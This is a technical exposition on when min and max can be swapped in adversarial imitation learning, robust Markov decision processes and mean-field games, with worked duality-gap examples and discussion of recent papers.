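The regret argument does not show whether the players' latest choices converge. The simplest test case is the payoff $xy$, which one player tries to lower by changing $x$ and the other tries to raise by changing $y$. Its only saddle point in the plane is $(0,0)$. The one-state imitation game has exactly this form, with $x = p - 1/2$ and $y = r_b - r_a$.

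Suppose both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time:

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x.$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, so the players spiral outwards. With $\eta = 0.1$ the distance grows by 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large. Limiting $x$ and $y$ to an interval around 0 stops this growth, but the players keep circling.

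Alternating the steps helps a little. If the second player responds to the first player's new choice, so that $y' = y + \eta x'$, the quantity $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ stays constant. For $\eta$ below 2, the players then circle on an ellipse without converging to the saddle point or spiralling away from it. Their average does converge to it. Each step changes $x$ by $-\eta y$, so the average of $y$ over $K$ rounds is $(x_0 - x_K)/(\eta K)$, which shrinks like $1/K$. The same holds for $x$.

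Simultaneous steps also give a good average if they are small enough. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{K}$, the distance grows by a factor of less than 1.65 over $K$ rounds, and the averages are of order $1/\sqrt{K}$.

Regularisation makes the latest choices converge too. Adding $\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2$ to the payoff penalises each player for moving away from 0. A simultaneous step now multiplies the distance from 0 by $\sqrt{(1 - \eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2}$. With $\eta = \tau = 0.1$ this factor is about 0.995, so over 1,000 steps the distance shrinks by a factor of about 145 instead of growing by that much. The penalty does not move the saddle point in this example, but it usually does.

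### Recent convergence results

Kalogiannis and colleagues apply this remedy to zero-sum convex Markov games. In these games, two players act in the same environment, and each player's objective is convex or concave in its own occupancy measure when the other's policy is fixed. They subtract a small multiple of the squared length of one player's occupancy measure from the payoff, so that player's best response is unique and changes smoothly with the opponent's policy. The players take alternating gradient steps, with a different step size for each player.

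This method provably reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. A version that nearly solves one player's problem before each of the other player's steps needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{5.5}$ steps. If both objectives already have enough curvature, the number of steps grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The bounds require every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, and they get worse as the smallest such probability shrinks. In tests on repeated rock-paper-scissors with an extra useless move, stronger regularisation made the method converge faster but to a less accurate solution. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, a 2026 paper on the same class of games, gives further learning algorithms and a new proof that equilibria exist.

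Most earlier guarantees for imitation have an error of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, the adversary's low-regret updates alone contribute a term of this order. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error to order $1/K + 1/N$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of expert demonstrations. With this method, making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

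Their method penalises the learner for moving away from a reference policy, with weight $\tau$, and the adversary for large rewards, with weight $\alpha$. These penalties add curvature, which offsets much of the error from noisy data. The reward class must be convex, and the final policy is again drawn at random from all $K$ policies at the start of each episode.

The faster rate applies to the game with the penalties. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the original imitation game, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ would have to shrink roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The bound contains terms of order $1/(\tau K)$ and $1/(\alpha N)$, so $K$ and $N$ would then have to grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as before.

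## What happens when the adversary also controls the dynamics?

So far the adversary has chosen only rewards, and the learner has known the transition probabilities. In practice people often estimate transitions from limited data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates may do badly under the true ones. A robust Markov decision process guards against this by letting an adversary choose the transition probabilities $P$ from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, such as all values within some distance of the estimates. The learner looks for the policy with the best worst case,

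$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P),$$

where $J(\pi, P)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under $P$ for a known reward.

When only the rewards are uncertain, the two orders of play give the same value for every convex and compact set of rewards, as Grand-Clément also proves. This holds because the value is linear in both the occupancy measure and the reward, and the set of occupancy measures does not depend on the reward. With uncertain transitions, this argument fails because $P$ appears in the flow constraints, so each choice of $P$ gives a different polytope. A learner that moves first can commit to a policy but not to an occupancy measure, which also depends on the adversary's choice of $P$.

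### Two routes with one unknown

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Each route offers two trials, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if at least one trial succeeds. Each trial succeeds with probability $p$ on route 1 and $1-p$ on route 2. The adversary picks a single $p$ between 0 and 1 for both routes.

Route 1 succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ and route 2 with probability $1-p^2$. If the agent takes route 1 with probability $x$, its value is

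$$x\big(1-(1-p)^2\big) + (1-x)(1-p^2) = 1 - x + 2xp - p^2.$$

This is concave in $p$, so the adversary's best reply is $p=0$ or $p=1$, which gives the agent a success probability of $1-x$ or $x$. An agent that commits first therefore plays $x = 1/2$ and guarantees a success probability of $1/2$. If the adversary commits first, the agent takes the better route, so the adversary does best with $p = 1/2$. Either route then succeeds with probability $3/4$, and the duality gap is $3/4 - 1/2 = 1/4$.

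The uncertainty set is convex, because every transition probability is linear in $p$. The gap comes from the products of $p$ that appear when a run passes through two uncertain trials. With a single trial on each route, the value would be $xp + (1-x)(1-p)$, which is linear in $p$, and max-min and min-max would both equal $1/2$.

This extends to any problem in which each run passes through at most one uncertain transition. Value is then linear in $P$ for a fixed policy, and a learner with memory can average any two policies by tossing a coin at the start. Fan's theorem therefore implies that the max-min and min-max values are equal for every convex and compact uncertainty set.

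Randomising would also help the adversary. If it could commit to a coin toss between $p=0$ and $p=1$, either route would succeed half the time, and both values would be $1/2$. Setting $p = 1/2$ is not equivalent, because the two trials on a route then succeed or fail independently. This is the same difficulty as earlier, when averaging two policies' action probabilities did not average their occupancy measures.

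Such randomisation always eliminates the duality gap if the list of possible transition probabilities is finite and the learner may use memory. But in the swapped order, the learner has to act without knowing which transitions the adversary drew, so its problem is no longer ordinary reinforcement learning. Grand-Clément reports that this problem is NP-hard even with only two equally likely sets of transition probabilities.

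### Solving the game one state at a time

The minimum and maximum can still be swapped, by a different argument, when the adversary can choose transitions separately in each state. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it contains every combination of the allowed transitions out of the individual states. It is sa-rectangular if the adversary can also choose separately for each action. Memoryless policies have the same state-by-state structure, because the learner can choose its action probabilities in one state without restricting its choice in another.

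The argument uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big).$$

If we hold the values $v(s')$ fixed, the right side describes a one-step game whose payoff is linear in the action probabilities at $s$ and in the transition probabilities out of $s$. If the allowed transitions out of $s$ form a convex, compact set, Sion's theorem shows that this game has the same value whichever player chooses first. We write $Tv(s)$ for that value. Changing every entry of $v$ by at most $c$ changes $Tv$ by at most $\gamma c$, so applying $T$ repeatedly converges to the unique solution $v^*$ of $v = Tv$.

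In each state, the one-step game with $v^*$ as the future values has a saddle point. The learner's choices at these saddle points form a policy $\pi^*$, and the adversary's form transition probabilities $P^*$, which belong to the uncertainty set by rectangularity. If the learner follows $\pi^*$, no allowed transitions make the one-step payoff in any state less than $v^*$. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that $\pi^*$ is worth at least $v^*$. Under $P^*$, no action makes the one-step payoff greater than $v^*$, so no policy is worth more, even one with memory. The pair $(\pi^*, P^*)$ is therefore a saddle point of the whole game.

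One of Grand-Clément's examples, restated here, shows how this works when value is not linear in $P$. In a single state, action $a$ succeeds with probability $p$ and pays 1, while action $b$ succeeds with probability $1-p$ and pays 2. Success ends the task. After a failure the agent tries again, with $\gamma = 1/2$. If the learner plays $a$ with probability $x$ every time, its value is

$$\frac{2\big(xp + 2(1-x)(1-p)\big)}{1 + xp + (1-x)(1-p)}.$$

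The one-step game is much simpler. If $v$ is the value of the state, a failure is worth $v/2$, and the payoffs are:

| | $p = 1$ | $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | $1$ | $v/2$ |
| Action $b$ | $v/2$ | $2$ |

Setting the value of this game equal to $v$ gives $3v^2 - 12v + 8 = 0$, whose relevant solution is $v = 2 - 2/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.845$. The learner plays $a$ with probability $\sqrt{3}-1 \approx 0.73$, and the adversary sets $p$ to the same number. Both orders give 0.845. Starting from $v=0$ and applying $T$ repeatedly gives 0.667, 0.810, 0.838 and 0.844.

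In larger problems, each round requires solving one such game per state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reduces these games to simpler projection problems for several common uncertainty sets. The resulting algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for known transitions.

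### Convexity and memory

The three-state example from the start shows what convexity contributes. Suppose one action now leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. Only the start state has uncertain transitions, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular whichever values of $p$ we allow. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the values are:

| What the adversary may choose | Learner first, no memory | Learner first, with memory | Adversary first |
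|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ | $1/3$ | $5/12$ | $2/3$ |
| Any $p$ between 0 and 1 | $1/3$ | $1/3$ | $1/3$ |
| 0 or 1 for each action separately | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

In the first row, a learner with memory first picks each action with probability $1/2$. After one step it knows $p$ and can reach the good state on every later visit. When the adversary may choose any $p$, it picks $p = 1/2$, which makes both actions equally good, so knowing $p$ doesn't help the learner.

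If only the rewards are uncertain, memory never raises the guarantee of a learner that observes just states and actions, because every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. Grand-Clément points out that this changes if the learner also sees its rewards. It may then be able to work out which reward the adversary chose, and memory can help when the set of rewards is not convex.

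The set in the last row of the table is sa-rectangular and not convex, yet it has no gap. The adversary can pick the worst transitions for each action regardless of how often the learner plays it, so the adversary loses nothing by moving first. Grand-Clément proves that for every compact sa-rectangular set, both orders of play give the same value and some deterministic policy is optimal.

### What rectangularity costs

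Making an uncertainty set rectangular can close the duality gap, but it may also lower the learner's guarantee. Suppose that in the two-route problem $p$ lies within $\delta$ of $1/2$. The learner can guarantee $3/4 - \delta^2$ if it commits first and can get $3/4$ if the adversary commits first. A rectangular set would let the adversary choose each trial's success probability separately within the same range. It would choose the lowest each time, and both values would be $3/4 - \delta - \delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the rectangular set removes a gap of 0.01 but lowers the guarantee from 0.74 to 0.64.

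In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make the same objection geometrically. If the plausible transitions form a ball around the estimates, the smallest rectangular set containing that ball has corners where the estimates are badly wrong in every state at once. As the number of states grows, the ball's share of the rectangular set's volume shrinks exponentially. A learner using the rectangular set therefore prepares mostly for very unlikely combinations of errors.

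Researchers have therefore looked for less pessimistic sets that still allow a Bellman equation. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study when a state-by-state equation gives the correct worst-case value of a fixed policy. This requires a single choice of transitions that is worst in every state at once. They show that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets meet this requirement for all rewards, including rewards that depend on the next state.

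Some other sets qualify when the reward depends only on the current state and action. In an r-rectangular set, for instance, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of $r$ underlying distributions, which the adversary chooses independently of one another. Several states may share an underlying distribution. With such rewards, the adversary wants each underlying distribution to lead to states with low future value, wherever the agent starts. If the reward also depends on the next state, the worst choice of a shared distribution may differ between states. Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that whenever a non-rectangular set qualifies in this way, some rectangular set gives exactly the same results. The non-rectangular set may describe the uncertainty more naturally, but it does not make the assessment of a policy less pessimistic.

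These results are about the Bellman equation, and the swap can be valid even when that equation fails. With one trial on each route, both orders give $1/2$ although the two routes share $p$. A state-by-state calculation would set $p = 0$ on route 1 and $p = 1$ on route 2, which would wrongly imply that the agent can guarantee no reward.

### When states share a budget

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which an agent moves around a network and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting node. The adversary chooses the transitions, but the probabilities of moving into each node must also add up to 1, which links the choices in different states. The adversary keeps the reward low by delaying the agent's return, and the longest delay comes from a tour that visits every node once before returning, if the network has one. Computing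 the policy's worst-case value would therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

Kumar and colleagues show that this kind of hardness proof does not carry over to balls around the estimated transitions. In such a ball, one total budget limits the errors in all states together. For each way of dividing the budget among state-action pairs, the adversary's options form an sa-rectangular set, and the ball is the union of these sets. This leads to a formula for the worst-case value of a fixed policy:

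$$\min_{P} J(\pi, P) = J(\pi, \hat{P}) - \max_{b,\,k} \frac{\gamma\, \big(\sum_s d(s)\, b(s)\big)\big(\sum_s k(s)\, v(s)\big)}{1 + \gamma \sum_s k(s)\, w(s)}.$$

Let $\hat{P}$ denote the estimated transitions. The adversary chooses $b$ and $k$, where $b(s)$ is the part of its budget spent in state $s$, averaged over the policy's actions, and $k(s)$ is how much the probability of moving to $s$ falls per unit spent. Under $\hat{P}$, $d(s)$ is the time the policy spends in $s$, $v(s)$ is the value of $s$, and $w(s)$ is what that value would be if $b$ were the reward. The loss tends to be large when the policy spends much of its time in states where the adversary spends its budget, and when the shift moves probability away from valuable states.

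The paper's "dual formulation" describes the adversary's reply to a fixed policy. It does not show that the players can move in either order without changing the value. With a shared budget, the order can matter. Suppose each of the two trials on each route normally succeeds with probability $1/2$, and the adversary may lower these four probabilities by a total of 1. If the learner commits first, it takes each route half the time. The adversary then uses its whole budget to make one route always fail, and the learner's value is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = 3/8$. If the adversary commits first, it has to guard against both routes, so it lowers every probability to $1/4$, and the learner gets $1 - (3/4)^2 = 7/16$. The two orders would give the same value for any fixed division of the budget, but a learner that moves first does not know the division.

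The shape of the budget also matters. If the squares of the four reductions can sum to at most $1/4$, concentrating on one route becomes less effective. The adversary's best move in both orders is then to lower every probability by $1/4$, and both values are $7/16$.

### Unknown rewards and transitions together

If the adversary controls both rewards and transitions, even a convex, rectangular set may not be enough. The expected reward for an action is a sum of transition probabilities times rewards, so when both are uncertain, it contains products of unknowns after a single step.

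The numbers from the two-route problem can arise this way in one state. Suppose action $a$ reaches a goal with probability $p$ and gives reward $2-p$ there, while action $b$ reaches it with probability $1-p$ and gives reward $1+p$. These probabilities and rewards are linear in $p$, so the uncertainty set is a line segment, and it is s-rectangular because only one state is uncertain. But the expected rewards, $p(2-p) = 1-(1-p)^2$ and $(1-p)(1+p) = 1-p^2$, are quadratic in $p$. The learner again secures $1/2$ if it commits first and gets $3/4$ if the adversary does.

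Grand-Clément therefore requires the set of possible pairs of expected rewards and transition probabilities to be convex, compact and s-rectangular. Without these conditions, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard, even when the original set is a rectangular polytope. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the expected reward is the reward itself, so the products disappear. The adversary must still be able to choose the rewards separately in each state, which was not required when the transitions were known.

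## Does the swap survive when the dynamics depend on the population?

One driver who changes route has almost no effect on traffic. But if every car runs the same software, changing that software also changes the traffic each car meets. The transition probabilities then depend on the learner's policy, so the two earlier proofs that the occupancy set is convex no longer apply. The swap can still be valid if the population's dynamics are particularly simple or if the learner can copy the expert exactly.

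### Mean-field games

A mean-field game is a model of infinitely many identical agents, each responding to the distribution of all the others. Ramponi and colleagues use a finite horizon, with steps numbered from 0 to $H-1$. If $\rho_n$ is the population's distribution over states at step $n$, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ gets the reward $r(s,a,\rho_n)$ and moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,\rho_n)$. When everyone follows the policy $\pi$, the distribution evolves as

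$$\rho^{\pi}_{n+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}_n(s)\, \pi_n(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,\rho^{\pi}_n).$$

A single agent is too small to affect this distribution. If it follows $\pi'$ while everyone else follows $\pi$, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose transitions vary over time, and its value is $J(\pi', \rho^{\pi})$. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but lets rewards and transitions depend on the population's actions as well as its states.

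A policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by deviating from it alone. Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \rho^{\pi}) - J(\pi, \rho^{\pi}).$$

Mean-field control instead maximizes the value of a policy that everyone follows, $\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \rho^{\pi})$. The solution may not be an equilibrium. Suppose drivers choose between a main road, where the trip always takes an hour, and a shortcut, where it takes $x$ hours if a share $x$ of the drivers use it. Everyone taking the shortcut is an equilibrium, since switching to the main road saves no time. Mean-field control would put half the drivers on each road and cut the average trip to 45 minutes. But any driver could then cut their trip to 30 minutes by always taking the shortcut, so this policy has an exploitability of 15 minutes.

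### Imitating a population

Ramponi and colleagues assume that the expert population is at a Nash equilibrium for an unknown reward. The learner wants a policy with low exploitability when everyone adopts it. Their bounds use three constants. For each unit of change in the population's distribution, rewards change by at most $L_r$ and transition probabilities by at most $L_P$, with changes in distributions measured in $\ell_1$ distance. In the expert's population, rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in absolute value.

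| Dynamics | What the error $\varepsilon$ measures | Bound on exploitability, divided by $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Action probabilities | $H^2(r_{\max} + 2L_r)$ |
| Fixed | Occupancy measures | $H(r_{\max} + 2L_r)$ |
| Population-dependent | Action probabilities | $H^2 r_{\max} + 2(1+L_P)^H (L_r + r_{\max})/L_P^2$ |
| Population-dependent | Occupancy measures, while everyone else follows the expert | $H r_{\max} + 2(1+L_P)^H (L_r + r_{\max})/L_P$ |
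| Population-dependent | Occupancy measures, while everyone follows the learner | $H(r_{\max} + 2L_r) + 3H^2 L_P\, r_{\max}$ |

In each row, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error at any step. For action probabilities, the error at each step is an average over the states the expert visits.

In the first two rows, the population affects only the rewards. The occupancy set is the same polytope as for a single agent, so the swap is valid when the adversary's rewards depend only on the step, state and action. These rewards are enough for imitation even though the true reward also depends on the population. To see why, compare an agent that deviates from the learner's policy with one that follows it:

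- Moving the deviating agent from the learner's population to the expert's changes its value by at most $H L_r \varepsilon$.
- In the expert's population, no deviation does better than the expert's policy.
- The expert's policy beats the learner's there by at most $H r_{\max} \varepsilon$.
- Moving the learner's policy back to its own population costs at most another $H L_r \varepsilon$.

The sum is the bound in the second row. The argument takes $\varepsilon$ as given, however the learner achieved it. The arguments for the other four bounds do the same, so none of the five bounds depends on swapping min and max.

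When the dynamics depend on the population, one can train a single learner while everyone else keeps following the expert. The transition probabilities are then $P(s' \mid s,a,\rho_n^{\pi_E})$, which the learner's policy does not affect, so the occupancy set is again a polytope and the swap is valid. Ramponi and colleagues write that all previous work on imitation in mean-field games implicitly did this, often with an estimate of the expert's distribution.

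*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* also freezes the population, but it requires the learner's policy to reproduce the expert's long-run distribution over states under the frozen transitions. This requirement adds only linear constraints, so the set stays convex. It also ensures that a population already at that distribution would stay there if everyone switched to the learner's policy.

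For a finite horizon, an exact match with the frozen population is enough. The learner then acts like the expert in every state the expert visits, so a population of learners follows the same path as the expert's. If the match is only approximate, small differences in the population change the transitions, which makes the differences larger and produces the factor $(1+L_P)^H$.

The last row avoids the exponential factor by comparing the expert's population with a population of learners. For $H = 25$, $L_P = r_{\max} = 1$ and $L_r = 0$, the bound is 1,900 times the error, compared with about 67 million times for the frozen population. Let $\mu^{\pi}$ now be the occupancy measure when everyone follows $\pi$, and let $J_f$ be the value under a reward $f$ that does not depend on the population. The learner's problem is

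$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{n} \big\|\mu_n^{\pi_E} - \mu_n^{\pi}\big\|_1 = \min_{\pi} \max_{|f| \le 1} \Big( J_f(\pi_E, \rho^{\pi_E}) - J_f(\pi, \rho^{\pi}) \Big).$$

If the swap is valid, the inner problem becomes $\max_{\pi} J_f(\pi, \rho^{\pi})$, which is a mean-field control problem. Ramponi and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the reinforcement learning step in adversarial imitation with a mean-field control algorithm. They note that the occupancy set may not be convex, but they leave the question open and assume that the swap works, "even if heuristically".

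When the match is exact and the values are equal, the expert's population is the best joint outcome under this method's reward $f$. Under the true reward it only has to be an equilibrium, so $f$ is not an estimate of what the agents want.

### The attractor game

Ramponi and colleagues illustrate their bounds with a two-state game. Everyone starts in $s_0$. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$, and nobody can leave $s_1$. Action $a_0$ keeps an agent in $s_0$, except that with probability $\min(1, L\rho(s_1))$ the agent moves to $s_1$, where $\rho(s_1)$ is the fraction of the population in $s_1$. Each step in $s_1$ gives a reward of $-1$. The expert always plays $a_0$, so nobody in its population ever reaches $s_1$.

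They consider learners that play $a_1$ with probability $\alpha$ at every step, and compute how a population's loss grows with each kind of error for $L$ from 0.01 to 2 and horizons $H$ from 3 to 100. The loss grows fastest with the error in action probabilities and slowest with the distance between the two populations' occupancy measures. The distance with a frozen population behaves like the distance between the two populations' occupancy measures when $L$ and $H$ are small, and more like the error in action probabilities when they are large.

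For $L = 1$ there is a simple formula. If a single learner joins the expert's population, it is still in $s_0$ after $n$ steps with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. If everyone follows the learner, the share still in $s_0$ is

$$(1-\alpha)^{2^n - 1},$$

because each step squares the previous share and multiplies it by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the probability for the single learner is about 90% after ten steps, while the share in a population of learners is about 0.003%. For other values of $L$ and a small $\alpha$, the share in $s_1$ starts out growing like $\alpha\big((1+L)^n - 1\big)/L$, which has the same exponential factor as the bounds.

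Ramponi and colleagues present the loss in this experiment as exploitability, but they compute the population's total time in $s_1$, which is how much worse it does than the expert's population. Exploitability compares the learner with a deviating agent in the same population, and the population affects that agent's transitions too. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $L = 1$ and $H = 25$, the loss is 18.6 out of a possible 24, but the exploitability is only about 0.19.

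In this game exploitability never exceeds $\alpha H^2/2$, so the game does not show that exploitability grows exponentially. It does show that a population of imitators can do far worse than the population it imitates. Ramponi and colleagues do not know whether their exponential bounds are tight. Their proof also bounds the loss as an intermediate step.

### Is the occupancy set convex?

Three time steps of the attractor game are enough to show that the set need not be convex. Let $x$ be the share of agents in $s_1$ at step 1. Even if nobody else chooses to leave, the crowd pulls away a fraction $Lx$ of the remaining $1-x$. As long as $Lx$ is at most 1, the share in $s_1$ at step 2 is therefore at least

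$$x + (1-x)Lx.$$

| Population, with $L = 1$ | Share in $s_1$ at step 1 | Share in $s_1$ at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | $0$ | $0$ |
| Everybody leaves at once | $1$ | $1$ |
| Average of these two | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| Half leave at once, nobody else chooses to | $1/2$ | $3/4$ |

No policy produces the average when $L > 0$, because a population with half its agents in $s_1$ at step 1 must have more than half there at step 2.

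Suppose the expert data are pooled from the first two populations, and the adversary can choose any reward between −1 and 1 for each step, state and action. When $L = 1$, a learner that commits first does best by sending half the agents to $s_1$ immediately. It matches the data at steps 0 and 1, but at step 2 it has $3/4$ of the agents in $s_1$ instead of $1/2$. The absolute differences sum to $1/2$, which is the min-max value. Sending fewer agents at first would reduce the error at step 2 but increase the error at steps 0 and 1 by more.

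If the adversary commits first, the learner can pick whichever of the two original populations does better under the reward, so the max-min value is 0 and the gap is $1/2$. For other values of $L$ up to 2, the same calculation gives a gap of $L/2$, so a weak dependence on the population causes only a small gap. If the adversary could reward only states and not actions, the gap for $L = 1$ would be about 0.414.

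The swapped problem can produce a much worse policy than these gaps suggest. Under every reward that is optimal for the adversary, the policies "nobody leaves" and "everybody leaves at once" are both best replies. Each is at distance 3 from the pooled data, six times as far as the policy with the best guarantee when $L = 1$.

Whether the occupancy set is convex depends on how one step's distribution determines the next. If the population's state-action distribution is $\mu$, its next state distribution is

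$$G(\mu)(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a,\rho), \qquad \rho(s) = \sum_a \mu(s,a).$$

The occupancy set is convex exactly when $G$ is affine on the distributions the population can reach at each step before the last. Affine means that $G$ maps a weighted average of distributions to the same weighted average of their values under $G$.

Suppose the set is convex, and take two populations with distributions $\mu_n$ and $\nu_n$ at step $n$. Some policy must produce the average of their occupancy measures. Under that policy, the next state distribution is both $G\left(\tfrac12(\mu_n+\nu_n)\right)$ and $\tfrac12\left(G(\mu_n)+G(\nu_n)\right)$, so the two must be equal. Conversely, if $G$ is affine, the average of two occupancy measures satisfies the population's equation at every step. Normalising this average over actions gives a policy that produces it, by the same induction as for fixed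 dynamics. The flow constraints are then linear, so the set is a polytope.

Transition probabilities that are linear in the population's distribution are not enough. They are linear in the attractor game when $L$ is at most 1, but $G$ multiplies the share that pulls by the share still in $s_0$, which gives the quadratic term $(1-x)Lx$.

This problem does not arise if the population affects everyone equally, whatever their own state and action. Suppose an agent's own action determines its move half the time, through fixed probabilities $K(s' \mid s,a)$. The rest of the time, the agent copies the state of a randomly chosen member of the population. Then

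$$P(s' \mid s,a,\rho) = \tfrac12 K(s' \mid s,a) + \tfrac12 \rho(s'), \qquad G(\mu)(s') = \tfrac12 \sum_{s,a} K(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a) + \tfrac12 \rho(s').$$

$G$ is linear in $\mu$, so the occupancy set is a polytope and the swap is valid, even though the dynamics depend on the population.

If the adversary can reward only states, the condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose that in the attractor game a crowd in $s_1$ keeps others away instead, so that $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $\tfrac12(1 - \rho(s_1))$. The share in $s_1$ at step 2 is then at least $x + \tfrac12(1-x)^2$. This is a convex function of $x$, so the possible pairs of shares at steps 1 and 2 form a convex set. The swap is therefore valid for rewards on states over these three steps, even though $G$ is not affine.

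### Private coins and public coins

A single agent can average the occupancy measures of two policies by tossing a coin at the start to choose which one to follow. In a population, the result depends on whether all agents share one toss or each tosses separately.

Suppose one public coin toss decides whether everyone follows $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$. The population then evolves under the chosen policy alone, so the expected occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The learner can reach every point of the convex hull by tossing such coins, which closes the gap. In the attractor game, a fair public coin that decides whether everybody or nobody leaves matches the pooled data exactly.

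Private coins do not have this effect. If each agent in the attractor game tosses its own coin, half leave at once and half intend to stay. With $L = 1$, those who leave pull away half of the rest, as in the last row of the table.

Private coins add nothing to what ordinary policies can do in an infinite population. The coin flips average out, so the population's distribution still follows a single path. Along this path each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and normalising the average occupancy measure gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancies. If everyone switches to that policy, the path stays the same.

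*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction in mean-field control. The agents' individual randomisation should average out as the population grows, but a random choice by a central planner still moves the whole distribution.

With finitely many agents, private coin flips do not average out completely. Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, give an example where agents should spread evenly over two states. In an infinite population, it is optimal for each agent to choose a state by flipping a private fair coin, because this splits the population exactly in half. But two agents that follow the same policy will sometimes end up in the same state, whatever probabilities they use.

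As with a single agent, choosing a policy at random helps only a learner that commits before the adversary chooses the reward. Bayraktar and Kara (2026) report a consistent result in *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*. For infinitely many agents that jointly influence a hidden state, they show that optimal control requires randomising over actions but not over whole policies.

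The public coin also gives a match only on average, as a single agent's coin toss does, and the agents need a shared signal to act on. For traffic, Ramponi and colleagues mention public routing recommendations, an example from an earlier study of imitation in mean-field games.

### Rewards that depend on the population

A gap can also appear with fixed dynamics if the adversary's rewards depend on the population. Suppose each agent decides whether to go to a certain place. If a share $x$ of them go, each one there gets a reward of $k_1 + k_2 x$, and the others get 0. The adversary picks $k_1$ and $k_2$ between −1 and 1. The possible values of $x$ form a line segment and the possible coefficients form a square, so both sets are convex. But the population's average reward is

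$$k_1 x + k_2 x^2,$$

which is not linear in $x$.

Let the expert data be pooled from two populations, one where nobody goes and one where everybody does. Their average reward is $(k_1 + k_2)/2$. A learner that commits to $x$ first faces a worst-case gap of

$$\big|\tfrac12 - x\big| + \big|\tfrac12 - x^2\big|.$$

This has a minimum of about 0.207 at $x = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. If the adversary commits first, either $x = 0$ or $x = 1$ does at least as well as the data, so the max-min value is 0 and the duality gap is about 0.207. A public coin closes this gap too, because it matches the averages of both $x$ and $x^2$.

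The gap disappears if the adversary can use only rewards that do not increase with crowding ($k_2 \le 0$). The expert's average reward minus the learner's is then convex in $x$ and linear in the coefficients, so Sion's theorem applies. If the learner chooses $x = 1/2$, the payoff is $k_2/4$, which is never positive, so both values are 0.

The same reasoning works for larger games. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, study rewards that are weakly monotone, which means that for any two policies with occupancy measures $\mu$ and $\nu$,

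$$\sum_{n,s,a} \big( r(s,a,\rho^{\mu}_n) - r(s,a,\rho^{\nu}_n) \big)\big( \mu_n(s,a) - \nu_n(s,a) \big) \le 0,$$

where $\rho^{\mu}$ and $\rho^{\nu}$ are the corresponding state distributions. Roughly speaking, rewards must not rise on balance in the places that gain agents. When rewards are linear in the population's distribution, this is equivalent to the average value being concave in the occupancy measure. The swap is therefore valid for any convex and compact class of such rewards, as long as the dynamics are fixed.

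Congestion is a typical case. In Makkar and colleagues' routing game, a shipment's reward falls as its route gets slower, and each link's delay depends on its traffic. If delays rise linearly with traffic, the total delay is convex in the distribution over routes.

*Convexifying Mean-Field Control* (Yu, You and Pei, 2026) uses a continuous version of this condition to plan the movements of drone swarms. Each drone's dynamics are independent of the swarm, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. The drones also incur a cost that depends on how close they are to one another. This cost is quadratic in the occupancy measure, and it is convex if the function describing the interaction between two drones is positive semidefinite.

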